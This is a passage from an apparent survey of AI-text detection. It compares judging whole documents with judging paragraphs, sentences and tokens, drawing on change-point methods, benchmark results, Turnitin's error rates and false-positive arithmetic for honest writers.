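Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, pool evidence differently. They borrow a method that statisticians use to find sudden shifts in a series of measurements. Each sentence gets a score from an existing detector, and the method looks for places where the typical score changes. For a possible boundary t, it compares the text on either side:

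W(t) = √(L × R / (L + R)) × |average score before t − average score after t|

Each sentence has a weight, which can be its number of tokens. L and R are the total weights on the left and right, and the averages use the same weights. Weighting matters because a long sentence's score is usually more reliable than a short one's.

Suppose three sentences come before a possible boundary. Two have 20 tokens each and score 0.2 and 0.4, and the third has only 5 tokens and scores 2.1. Two sentences of 20 tokens follow, scoring 1.4 and 1.6. A plain average gives 0.9 before the boundary and 1.5 after it, a difference of 0.6. Weighting by token count makes the short sentence's high score count for less, so the average before the boundary falls to 0.5 and the difference grows to 1.0. The square root is about 4.6, so W is also about 4.6. The square root shrinks when either side is short, which stops a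 few unusual words from creating a boundary on their own.

The method computes W for many random stretches of the document and keeps those where W passes a threshold. It places a boundary in the shortest of these stretches and repeats the search on either side. It then scores each segment as one text, sorts the segments into two groups, and labels the group with the higher scores machine-generated.

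To test this, Li and colleagues took 100 human documents from each of three collections and had a language model write part of each, so that every document had one boundary between human and machine text, at a random place. They measured window error, which is the average difference between the numbers of true and predicted boundaries inside a window moved along the text, so zero is perfect. "Extra boundaries" below is the average number found beyond the true one.

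| Method, on the Story collection | Window error | Extra boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | 0.91 | 12.5 |
| Majority vote over neighbouring sentences | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Change points, unweighted | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Change points, weighted | 0.28 | 2.6 |

When each sentence of a story was judged separately, the labels switched between "human" and "machine" about a dozen times too often. Pooling removed most of the extra switches. Weighting sentences by length did not change the window error here, and it produced more false boundaries. It did help in another experiment on stories, where giving long sentences more weight cut the error from 0.36 to 0.25 for passages by Claude and from 0.45 to 0.37 for passages by GPT-5-mini.

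The best method's error of 0.28 on stories is only slightly better than the score of a method that found no boundaries at all. Li and colleagues also ran TextTiling, an old method that divides a text by topic, and its window error was 0.31 although it found no boundary in any story. The other two collections give better support. TextTiling again found no boundaries, and its errors were 0.31 on news and 0.29 on encyclopedia text, against 0.10 and 0.19 for weighted change points.

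The final sorting step carries a risk for honest writers. Once the method finds a boundary, it divides the segments into a human group and a machine group, so it will normally label at least one segment as machine-generated. A false boundary in an honest essay would therefore lead to a false accusation, perhaps covering many sentences. When the method finds no boundary, it classifies the document as a whole. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a suitable threshold, the method will usually find no boundary in a text by a single author. But their experiments measure how accurately it places boundaries, not false positives on honest documents, and the extra boundaries in the stories suggest that their threshold was too lenient for some kinds of writing.

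### Below the sentence

The argument against labelling whole paragraphs also applies to sentences. If a student starts a sentence and her word processor finishes it, any single label for the sentence is wrong about part of it. Lu and colleagues therefore label each token.

The score of a single token is too noisy to use, so the method replaces it with a weighted average of the scores in a window around it, in which nearer tokens count for more. The width of the window is hard to choose because a narrow one leaves the noise in, while a wide one may include another author's tokens. The method chooses a width separately for each token. It starts with a narrow window and widens it for as long as the new average agrees with the earlier ones, within their margins of error. When the window reaches another author's text, the averages should start to disagree, and the widening stops.

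In one case study, the method assigned 94% of the tokens in a co-written abstract to the right author. The result is promising, but it comes from one abstract that was known to be mixed. The method sets its threshold at the point that best divides the document's own scores into a high group and a low group. Almost any text has some higher and some lower scores, so the method would apparently mark part of a wholly human document as machine-written too, unless another check came first.

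Token labels let a boundary fall anywhere, but each label still depends on evidence pooled from the surrounding words. When Li and colleagues tried their own method on tokens, the window error was 0.22 for machine passages of 100 tokens and 0.38 for passages of 40.

### Short insertions

Pooling works by borrowing evidence from neighbours, and it assumes that they usually have the same author. A single machine sentence between two human ones breaks that assumption. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by varying the width of their voting window and the number of passages they inserted in each article. More passages meant shorter ones. The figures are average precision for GPT-2 text:

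| Sentences per window | One passage | Two passages | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 61.6 | 56.0 |

A five-sentence window worked far better than judging each sentence alone when there was one long passage, but slightly worse when there were three short ones. People using the detector don't know in advance which case applies.

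Change-point detection has a similar limit. Li and colleagues can guarantee accurate boundaries only if the shortest segment carries enough weight, which roughly means enough tokens. The required amount rises as the typical human and machine scores get closer together. A one-sentence insertion will often fall short. It may still be detectable, but the detector has little more than the sentence itself to work with, which is the problem that pooling was supposed to solve. Sentence labels are therefore least able to find the one-sentence edits that are the best reason for using them.

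### Artificial mixtures

Whether this matters in practice depends on how people mix their writing with a machine's, and the designers of most benchmarks choose that mix themselves. In 2024, Zeng, Liu and colleagues argued in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* that documents with one human part and one machine part were too simple. They used CoAuthor instead, a collection of 1,445 stories and essays that 63 people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.

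| Benchmark | Origin of the mixture | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SeqXGPT's | A model continues a human opening | One boundary |
| Zhang and colleagues' news articles | Model passages replace parts of an article | One to three passages |
| MOSAIC | A model fills gaps in a human text | One to three blocks, about 30% of sentences |
| OpAI-Bench | A model rewrites sentences picked in random order | Scattered, from 15% to 100% of sentences |
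| CoAuthor | People accept, edit or reject suggestions | Often ten or more boundaries |

Detection on CoAuthor was poor. Zeng and colleagues measured agreement with the true labels using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their best detector reached 0.40, and only 0.52 when they supplied the true boundaries. They suggest that the writers made the task harder by choosing suggestions they liked and often editing them, which brought the machine text closer to their own.

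Pooling sentences helped only where authorship changed rarely. In texts with an average run of three sentences or fewer, classifying each sentence individually gave a mean kappa of 0.30, while methods that first looked for boundaries between authors scored between 0.13 and 0.27. In texts with runs of more than six sentences, classifying sentences individually came last, at 0.26, but the best boundary method scored only 0.28. Zeng and colleagues explain that a missed boundary joins sentences by different authors, so any single label is wrong for some of them, whereas an unnecessary boundary only shortens the text to be judged.

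Li and colleagues later tested the same collection and got a seemingly opposite result, but they measured where the boundaries fell, while Zeng and colleagues measured who wrote each sentence. Li and colleagues' change-point methods had a window error of 0.36, against 0.70 when sentences were judged separately. A method that places too few boundaries can still do well on window error while attributing sentences to the wrong author, and the change-point methods missed more than two boundaries per text on average.

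CoAuthor also gives a skewed picture of real writing. Its interface offered suggestions about a sentence at a time, from a model that is now very old. Zeng and colleagues note that a student making the least effort might write an opening and let a chatbot write the rest, which would produce the kind of document they found too simple, with a single boundary between human and machine text.

Bsharat and colleagues built OpAI-Bench to follow a text through eight rounds of revision. In the first round, a model polishes 15% of the sentences, and by the last it has rewritten all of them. The model edits sentences in random order, so early edits tend to stand alone among human sentences, which makes this a severe test of pooling. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed schedule is artificial. But unlike MOSAIC, the benchmark keeps the original, wholly human version of every document. The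 next table shows the share of sentences flagged in the original and final versions by AdaLoc and by Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to label each sentence.

| Kind of text | AdaLoc, original | AdaLoc, final | Claude Haiku, original | Claude Haiku, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 14.9% | 29.8% | 8.8% | 64.3% |
| News articles | 13.4% | 16.9% | 8.1% | 27.3% |
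| Government reports | 5.3% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 30.7% |
| Scientific abstracts | 3.3% | 5.6% | 46.8% | 71.7% |

The essays averaged 21 sentences, so AdaLoc would wrongly flag about three sentences in a typical essay written without AI. On government reports, it flagged human-written sentences as often as rewritten ones, so its flags could not distinguish between them. Claude Haiku did better on the essays but flagged nearly half of the human-written sentences in scientific abstracts.

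Neither detector was trained on this benchmark. Detectors trained on it were generally more stable, although their accuracy still varied with the subject and the editing model. Some of the misses in the final versions may be excusable, given the dispute over how to label edited text, but the flags on the original versions are clear errors because no model had edited them.

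## The case for judging the whole document

Judging the whole document gives the detector the most text to work with and only one chance to accuse an honest writer. GPTZero says, on a help page updated in October 2026, that its classifier is more accurate on documents than on paragraphs, and more accurate on paragraphs than on sentences. Even if a detector judged a sentence as reliably as an essay, judging the document once would still give it fewer chances to make a false accusation than judging each sentence.

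### How false flags add up

Suppose a person wrote all k units of a document, and the detector has the same false positive rate, p, on each. It leaves any one unit unflagged with probability 1 − p. If its errors on different units are independent, it leaves all of them unflagged with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 20 sentences and an FPR of 4%, (0.96)^20 is 0.44, so about 56% of honest essays would contain at least one flagged sentence. Other values give the following chances:

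| FPR per unit | 1 unit | 5 units | 20 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 4% | 18.5% | 55.8% | 87.0% |

A detector can offset this by flagging fewer sentences. To keep the chance of any false flag at 1% over 20 sentences, it needs an FPR of about 0.05% per sentence, or one error in 2,000. It would then miss more machine-written sentences. A document detector makes only one judgement, so its FPR can be the full 1%.

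### When errors cluster

Errors on the sentences of one essay are unlikely to be independent, because the sentences share an author and a subject. Clustering of errors changes how many writers are falsely flagged, but not the average number of false flags, which is 20 × 4% = 0.8 per essay in the example. If the detector always flagged either all 20 sentences of an honest essay or none, only 4% of honest essays would contain a flag.

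In a less extreme, more realistic case, the detector might wrongly flag 31% of sentences by the one writer in ten whose style it misclassifies, and 1% of everyone else's. The average false positive rate is still 4%.

| Honest essays of 20 sentences | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on one writer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average false flags per essay | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Essays with at least one false flag | 56% | 26% |
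| Essays with four or more false flags | 0.7% | 9% |

Clustering roughly halves the number of honest writers who receive any flag, so the simple formula overstates that danger. But a teacher who waits for four flags before acting would wrongly suspect about twelve times as many students as she would if errors were independent. Judging the whole essay might not much help writers whose style the detector misreads throughout, because extra words average out only random errors.

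The best evidence of how strongly errors cluster comes from texts written before chatbots were widely available, because nearly every flag on them is a mistake.

### Parliamentary texts, judged whole and by paragraph

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier in both ways to the same set of written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag.

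For training, Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 older human texts from each country. They had a language model summarise each text and a model write a new one from the summary alone, because they assumed a politician would start from a few key points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the English ones they used, and GPT-5 mini wrote the other half. They then split all the texts into paragraphs.

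Their classifier, called ICON, adds up weights for the words and pairs of words in a text:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … 

Here f is the value of a feature, such as how often a word appears, w is that feature's weight, and α is a constant. A word's weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are its counts in the machine and human texts. If a word occurs 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human texts, its weight starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The classifier labels a text machine-generated if s is zero or more.

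Suvanto and colleagues tried minimum paragraph lengths from 10 to 60 tokens, which in this study are whole words. They chose 30 because it gave the best results without discarding more than 30% of the paragraphs or leaving the two classes too uneven. On held-out paragraphs, the classifier was 95.0% accurate in English and 97.2% in Swedish, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. If a statement had eight paragraphs long enough to judge, and errors were independent at the 6.2% rate, about 40% of honest statements would have at least one paragraph falsely flagged.

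They therefore withheld a label from any paragraph whose s lay closer to zero than a cut-off T, because the classifier is right more often the further s lies from zero. They set T at 5.0 for English and 7.0 for Swedish, the lowest values at which accuracy on a separate set of paragraphs reached 98%. About 4% of the UK texts and 2% of the Swedish ones had no paragraph that met both conditions, and these texts received no verdict.

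They then judged newer texts both as a whole and by paragraph, flagging a text if at least one of its paragraphs was flagged. The earliest of these texts, from 2021 in the UK and the 2021–22 session in Sweden, predate ChatGPT.

| Share of texts flagged | UK, judged whole | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, judged whole | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before public chatbots | 0.13% | 2.35% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
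| 2026 (UK) or 2025–26 (Sweden) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Judging by paragraph produced about 18 times as many false flags as judging whole texts in the UK and about 33 times as many in Sweden, even though the cut-off protected only the paragraphs. This is good evidence for judging the whole document, with two reservations. First, each whole-text rate rests on a single wrongly flagged text, and one error in what must have been roughly 770 UK texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Second, Suvanto and colleagues measured accuracy on known machine text only for paragraphs, so nobody knows how many machine-written statements the whole-text verdict would catch, and its low false positive rate could simply reflect a detector that rarely flags anything.

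The formula for s gives a reason to worry that human paragraphs can hide a machine-written one. Apart from the constant and a few word pairs that cross paragraph breaks, a document's score is the sum of its paragraphs' scores. If eleven human paragraphs score −6 each and one machine paragraph scores +14, the document scores about −52 and passes as human.

The 2026 figures suggest that this happens in practice, but they cannot prove it because the texts have no true labels. Suvanto and colleagues searched them for chatbot names and related terms and found none that disclosed AI use. If the false positive rate had stayed at its 2021 level, false flags could account for at most 2.35 of the 15.5 percentage points in the UK. Most of the gap between 15.5% and 2.1% would then be statements with some machine-written paragraphs that the whole-text verdict missed. But the rate may have risen, since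 the paragraph method flagged 3.5% of UK texts from 2022, nearly all of which also predate ChatGPT. That increase amounts to about nine texts and could be chance, but it could also mean that official prose was already drifting away from the classifier's training texts.

A stricter cut-off removes most of the false flags. At T = 10, almost none of the pre-chatbot texts had a flagged paragraph, but the share of texts with a verdict fell to about 94% in Sweden and 82% in the UK. A cut-off of about 8 was enough in the UK and left about 90% of texts with a verdict. These percentages overstate coverage, because a text counts as classified if just one of its paragraphs passes the cut-off.

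The stricter cut-off probably also misses more machine text, though Suvanto and colleagues did not measure this. In one of their examples, a 42-word paragraph by a language model scored 13.6. When they replaced "United Kingdom" with "UK", which is more common in the human texts, the score dropped to 8.8. The classifier would still flag the edited paragraph at T = 5 but would give no verdict at T = 10.

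### From one essay to five

Errors can also add up across documents, because many decisions concern a person who has submitted several. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The deadline in 2022 fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so Isley and colleagues treat every flag on essays from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive.

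GPTZero and Pangram can each label an essay "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The table shows the results for 2021. The middle column applies the formula for five independent essays to the rate in the first column.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants expected, if independent | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
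| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The observed rates for applicants are only slightly below the expected ones. Errors on different essays by the same person were therefore close to independent, and the false positives do not seem to have been concentrated among a few applicants whose style always triggered them. Rounding makes the rows with the lowest rates less informative, but the others show the same pattern. In practice, the false positive rate per applicant was nearly five times the rate per essay.

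The same arithmetic applies to a student's whole degree. If she submits 40 honest papers and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest papers, she has about an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, assuming the errors are independent.

Counting "mixed" labels had an even larger effect. In 2021 it raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay sixfold at high confidence, and Pangram's about sixteenfold. In 2022, Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants. Isley and colleagues therefore counted only "AI" labels in their main analysis, and for GPTZero only those with high confidence. Only these definitions kept the average false positive rate per applicant below 1%, at 0.8% for GPTZero and 0.3% for Pangram.

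That choice has a drawback, because the programme banned partial use of AI too. In 2025, GPTZero gave 56.1% of applicants at least one high-confidence "AI" label, and including "mixed" labels raised the share to 71.5%. That 15-point increase is much larger than the 2 to 3 points that "mixed" labels had added before ChatGPT, so much of it probably reflects real use. An admissions office might reasonably include "mixed" labels when estimating how many applicants use AI, but it would have a much weaker case for rejecting someone because of one.

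These rates also depend on what text the document includes. Before the main analysis, Isley and colleagues removed essay prompts, headers and formatting marks left over from file conversion. Cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An office that uploaded the raw files might see more false flags than the table shows.

### Turnitin's 1% and 4%

In May 2023, Turnitin published the best-known comparison of error rates for documents and sentences. It reported a false positive rate of under 1% for documents and about 4% for sentences (Turnitin, 2023). The document figure is based on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT. It applies only to documents in which the detector marks more than 20% of the text as AI-written, because Turnitin had found more false positives among documents with lower scores.

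Turnitin explained the sentence figure as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which would be 4 of every 100 highlighted sentences. Researchers call this a false discovery rate, not a false positive rate. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection capability*, a follow-up post by Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, describes the figure the same way Turnitin did.

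The difference is large. Take 1,000 sentences, of which a language model wrote 100, and a detector with a TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 4%:

| | Highlighted | Not highlighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Machine-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

People wrote 36 of the 116 highlighted sentences, so the false discovery rate is 31%. To lower that rate to 4%, the detector would have to highlight only about 3 human sentences along with the 80 machine ones, a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

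A false discovery rate depends on how common machine text is. In a class where nobody used AI, every highlight would be wrong. Turnitin's 4% must therefore come from a particular mixture of human and machine writing, which neither post describes.

A later white paper gives the missing rate. Turnitin (2024) ran its detectors on 719,877 student papers from before 2019. The model launched in 2023 wrongly flagged 0.70% of the documents and 0.42% of the sentences. Its replacement, introduced in December 2023, wrongly flagged 0.51% and 0.33%. The actual false positive rate for sentences was therefore about a tenth of the commonly cited figure. At 0.42%, the formula gives an honest essay of 20 sentences an 8% chance of at least one false flag, rather than 56%.

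The same two rates show that Turnitin's errors cluster heavily within documents. The white paper counts a document as AI-generated if the detector flags more than 20% of its sentences, which means at least five in an essay of 20. If each sentence had an independent 0.42% chance of being wrongly flagged, about two honest essays of that length in 100 million would be counted as AI-generated, but the actual rate across documents was seven in a thousand.

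The detector's design probably explains part of this. It scored overlapping windows of five to ten sentences, moving forward one sentence at a time, and gave each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contained it. Sentence detectors pool evidence this way to reduce isolated errors, but a single misread passage could also produce a run of flagged sentences that looks like a pasted block.

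In documents that mixed human and AI writing, false flags clustered near the AI text. Turnitin found in 2023 that 54% of wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing, another 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three away. These errors mostly affect people who did use some AI, but the detector still attributes sentences they wrote themselves to a machine.

Turnitin measured these rates on its own product, though on a very large sample. They also vary with the kind of writing. The 2023 model's document FPR was about 1.3%, above the advertised 1%, on about 9,000 human texts from three collections that include work by English learners. The rate was nearly the same for native speakers and learners. The replacement model's rate was lower, at just under 0.9% for both groups.

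Turnitin has since become more cautious. In 2023 it raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and put an asterisk beside scores under 20%, but it kept showing those scores because teachers disliked having them hidden. According to the release notes for its *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin stopped showing these scores in July 2024. Its current help page still lists a minimum of 300 words of prose in English. For a score from 1% to 19%, the teacher sees "*%" instead of a number, and no sentences are highlighted.

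The same page describes a model updated in October 2026, which scores each sentence in the context of the surrounding text. The document's score is the percentage of sentences above a threshold. Turnitin therefore builds its document verdict from sentence labels, and it protects honest writers mostly by ignoring those labels when there are few.

### Mixed and edited documents

That protection also hides the kind of machine text that checking by sentence or paragraph is meant to find. The student in the example essay pasted one paragraph of ten, or five sentences of fifty. Even if Turnitin's detector labelled all fifty sentences correctly, the score would be 10%, and her teacher would see an asterisk and no highlights. The report would show where the pasted text was only if she had pasted at least twice as much.

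Short documents can produce the opposite mistake. Turnitin warns that its verdict on a text of only a few hundred words will be mostly "all or nothing", so it may flag a mixture of human and machine writing as entirely AI-generated. For example, it might attribute all of a 400-word answer to AI when the student wrote half of it.

Light editing causes more trouble, because every sentence may be partly the student's. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts that language models had polished to different degrees. GLTR, an early detector based on word probabilities, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts but 40.9% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. When a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B, made the changes, Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts and GPTZero 64.7%. A weak model may change more than it was asked to, so the last two figures could exaggerate the effect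 of a truly minor edit.

Detectors also flag scientific abstracts more often after a language model edits them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When a language model refined human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The paper treats this editing as within typical guidelines and counts the flags as a false-positive risk, though many would be correct under stricter labelling rules.

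A document verdict also doesn't reliably track how much of the text a model has changed. When Bsharat and colleagues followed documents through successive rounds of AI revision, the accuracy of zero-shot document detectors rose and fell differently across kinds of writing. More AI editing did not always make a document easier to classify. A teacher therefore can't conclude from a "human" verdict that a model changed little, or from a "machine" verdict that the student wrote little.

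## Why shorter text gives weaker evidence

Many detectors score a text by averaging over its tokens, and an average over few tokens is unreliable. This is the main statistical reason a document is easier to judge than a sentence. It also means that a threshold chosen for texts of one length can have a very different false positive rate on texts of another.

### How averaging separates the scores

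Suppose a detector gives each token a score. The scores average 0 in human text and 0.25 in machine-generated text, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 in both. A single token provides almost no evidence, because the two averages differ by only a quarter of the standard deviation.

A text's score is the average of its tokens' numbers. High and low numbers partly cancel out, so scores vary less from text to text than the numbers vary from token to token. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 1/√n for a text of n tokens, so halving it takes four times as much text. At 25 tokens it is 0.2, and human and machine scores overlap heavily. At 400 tokens it is 0.05, which puts the average human and machine scores five standard deviations apart, and the scores hardly overlap.

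Averages of many numbers also tend to follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average, and about 1% lies more than 2.326 above it. Statisticians write Φ(x) for the share below the point x standard deviations above the average, so the share above that point is 1 − Φ(x).

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this with Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises*. After "The sun also", a model might give "rises" a probability of 0.88, but after "The sun is" only 0.001. If the scores of nearby tokens rise and fall together, 100 tokens provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. A simple correction is to count n tokens as ρn independent ones, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If single-token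 scores have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√(ρn).

### A threshold set on long text

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, apply this reasoning to a detector that uses one threshold for texts of different lengths. Suppose its developer calibrates the threshold on human texts of 200 tokens, at an FPR of 1%. The threshold then lies 2.326 standard deviations above the average human score. On texts of 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold lies only 1.163 standard deviations above the average, and about 12% of human texts score higher.

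In general, let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and standard deviation for single human tokens, let n₀ be the length used for calibration, and let z be 2.326 for a 1% rate or 1.645 for a 5% rate. The threshold is

τ = μ₀ + zσ₀ / √(ρn₀)

At length n, the score's standard deviation is σ₀/√(ρn). Dividing the distance from μ₀ to τ by this gives z√(n/n₀), so

FPR at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Both σ₀ and ρ cancel out. If the average human score is the same at every length, the change in the FPR depends only on the original rate and the ratio of the two lengths. Janga and Zhan checked the formula on simulated scores with correlated tokens, using 200,000 test passages at each length:

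| Tokens | Threshold, in standard deviations above the human average | FPR from the formula | FPR in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1.16 | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 30.1% | 29.5% |

The agreement confirms the algebra, but it cannot show that real detectors behave this way, because the simulation used the formula's own assumptions.

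If they do, checking small units is much riskier than it would be at a constant error rate. With a threshold calibrated at 200 tokens, the FPR would be 5% for the example essay's 100-token paragraphs and 23% for its 20-token sentences. The student could then expect 0.45 false flags on the nine paragraphs she wrote and about ten on her forty-five sentences. At a constant FPR of 1%, she could expect 0.09 and 0.45.

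A developer can prevent this by choosing a separate threshold for each length, but doing so does not make short texts more informative. When Janga and Zhan recalibrated the simulated detector to a 1% false positive rate at every length, it flagged 60% of machine texts at 200 tokens, 31% at 100 and 7% at 20.

### How many tokens a detector needs

The same curves give the length at which a detector can reach both a low FPR and a useful TPR. To flag 80% of machine texts, the average machine score must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its average. For a 1% FPR, the threshold must itself lie 2.326 standard deviations above the average human score. The gap between the human and machine averages has to cover both distances. With μ₁ and σ₁ as the average and standard deviation for machine tokens,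 the shortest sufficient length is

n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

where z₁ is 2.326 for a 1% FPR and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% TPR.

Janga and Zhan's example uses the gap of 0.25 and standard deviations of 1 from above, with ρ about 0.54. Adding 2.326 and 0.842 gives 3.168, which divided by 0.25 is 12.67. Squaring that gives about 161, the number of tokens needed if they were independent. Dividing by ρ raises the number to 298. In the simulation, 300 tokens was the shortest tested length at which the detector flagged at least 80% of the machine texts.

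Small changes to the requirements have large effects:

| Requirement for an 80% TPR | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| FPR of 5% | 184 |
| FPR of 1% | 298 |
| FPR of 0.01%, the rate Hans and colleagues prefer | 618 |
| FPR of 1%, with half the gap between human and machine tokens | 1,193 |

The last row matters most for the future of detection. If language models come to write more like people and the gap halves, the same detector needs four times as much text to be as accurate. Changing the threshold cannot make up for this, because it only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

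### When the human average changes with length

Janga and Zhan then tested real detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, all from before chatbots. They cut each text to its first 10 to 200 tokens and set a single threshold at 200 tokens, aiming for a 5% FPR. Binoculars and the log-likelihood detector went wrong in opposite directions:

| Tokens | FPR from the formula | Binoculars, measured | Log-likelihood, measured |
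|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% |

Binoculars roughly followed the formula, because its average score on human text was the same at every length. The match is loose, partly because Binoculars divides one average by another and its human scores do not closely follow a normal distribution. Also, only 102 of the news articles had 200 tokens, so news made up 2.5% of the human texts at that length but a third at shorter lengths. This may explain some of the jump from 6.8% to 19.1% between 200 and 100 tokens, which is larger than the formula predicts.

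The log-likelihood detector flagged fewer human texts as they got shorter, because their average score fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, further below the threshold of about −2.77. The spread of the human scores more than tripled at 10 tokens, which on its own would have pushed many of them over the threshold. But the average had fallen so far that the threshold was almost two standard deviations above it. From these figures, Janga and Zhan predicted a false positive rate of about 2.5%, and the measured rate was lower.

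This protects human writers only because the detector now flags almost nothing. Machine scores also fell, from an average of −3.00 to −5.35. On the same fitted curves, the threshold would catch about 31% of machine texts at 200 tokens and about 1% at 10.

The scores fall because a language model predicts the beginning of a text badly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's average surprise at a token falls as a power law with the token's position, quickly at first and then more slowly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found that models with different designs improved with context at consistent rates, and concluded that the rate is a property of the text. They describe the uncertainty that more context could still remove as proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding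 tokens. They estimated γ at about 0.27 for Wikipedia articles and 0.33 for simple stories, so each doubling of the context removes roughly a sixth to a fifth of that uncertainty. Every token in a ten-token text has little context, whereas the average for a longer text includes many tokens that were easier to predict.

Binoculars probably avoids the shift because it divides the text's surprise by a baseline computed at the same positions, and both are high at the start of a text. This makes its scores comparable across lengths, but it also leaves short human texts fully exposed to the wider spread of scores.

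The position of the text matters too. Janga and Zhan's short texts were all openings of longer texts. If a detector processes a whole essay before scoring its thirtieth sentence, that sentence's tokens have plenty of context, and their average log-likelihood should not drop. Log-likelihood with a fixed threshold might then flag more human sentences, as Binoculars does. A detector that seems safe on separate short texts could therefore be unsafe on passages within a longer text.

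### Checking the minimum length on real scores

Applied to the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, the minimum-length formula gives a minimum of about 1,100 tokens for an 80% TPR at a 5% FPR, which is slightly longer than the whole example essay. This is an extrapolation, because Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, with a threshold calibrated for that length, log-likelihood flagged 36% of the machine texts and Binoculars flagged 59%.

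The figure depends heavily on the starting length. The formula gives about 6,000 when applied to the scores at 10 tokens instead. It assumes that the gap between the human and machine averages is the same at every length, but the measured gap was 0.13 at 10 tokens and 0.46 at 200. Short texts therefore had a wider spread of scores and a smaller gap, both of which make detection harder. The prompts may have contributed to the small gap, because they gave the model the first sentence of the human text as its topic, and a model that echoed this sentence would have opened much as the human writer did.

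This detector may need even more than 1,100 tokens. If the spread of human scores shrank in proportion to 1/√n, it would have been about 4.5 times smaller at 200 tokens than at 10, but it was only 3.3 times smaller. One explanation is that some texts are more predictable than others because of their subject or style, and adding tokens does not average that difference away.

The estimate does not apply to every detector. The log-likelihood scores came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a method with a larger gap per token needs less text. Trained detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero need not average over tokens, so the formulas do not describe them directly.

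### The theorem that more samples make detection possible

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proved that detection remains possible as language models come closer to human writing, if the two kinds of writing differ at all and the detector has enough samples from one source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) held the same view in *Position*, the version they published a year later.

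The theorem measures the difference by the total variation distance, δ. Human and machine texts may differ in how often they have a given property, such as containing a semicolon, and δ is the largest such difference in frequency for any property, however complicated. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. On a single text, no detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than δ. If δ is 0.1 and the FPR is 1%, the TPR is at most 11%.

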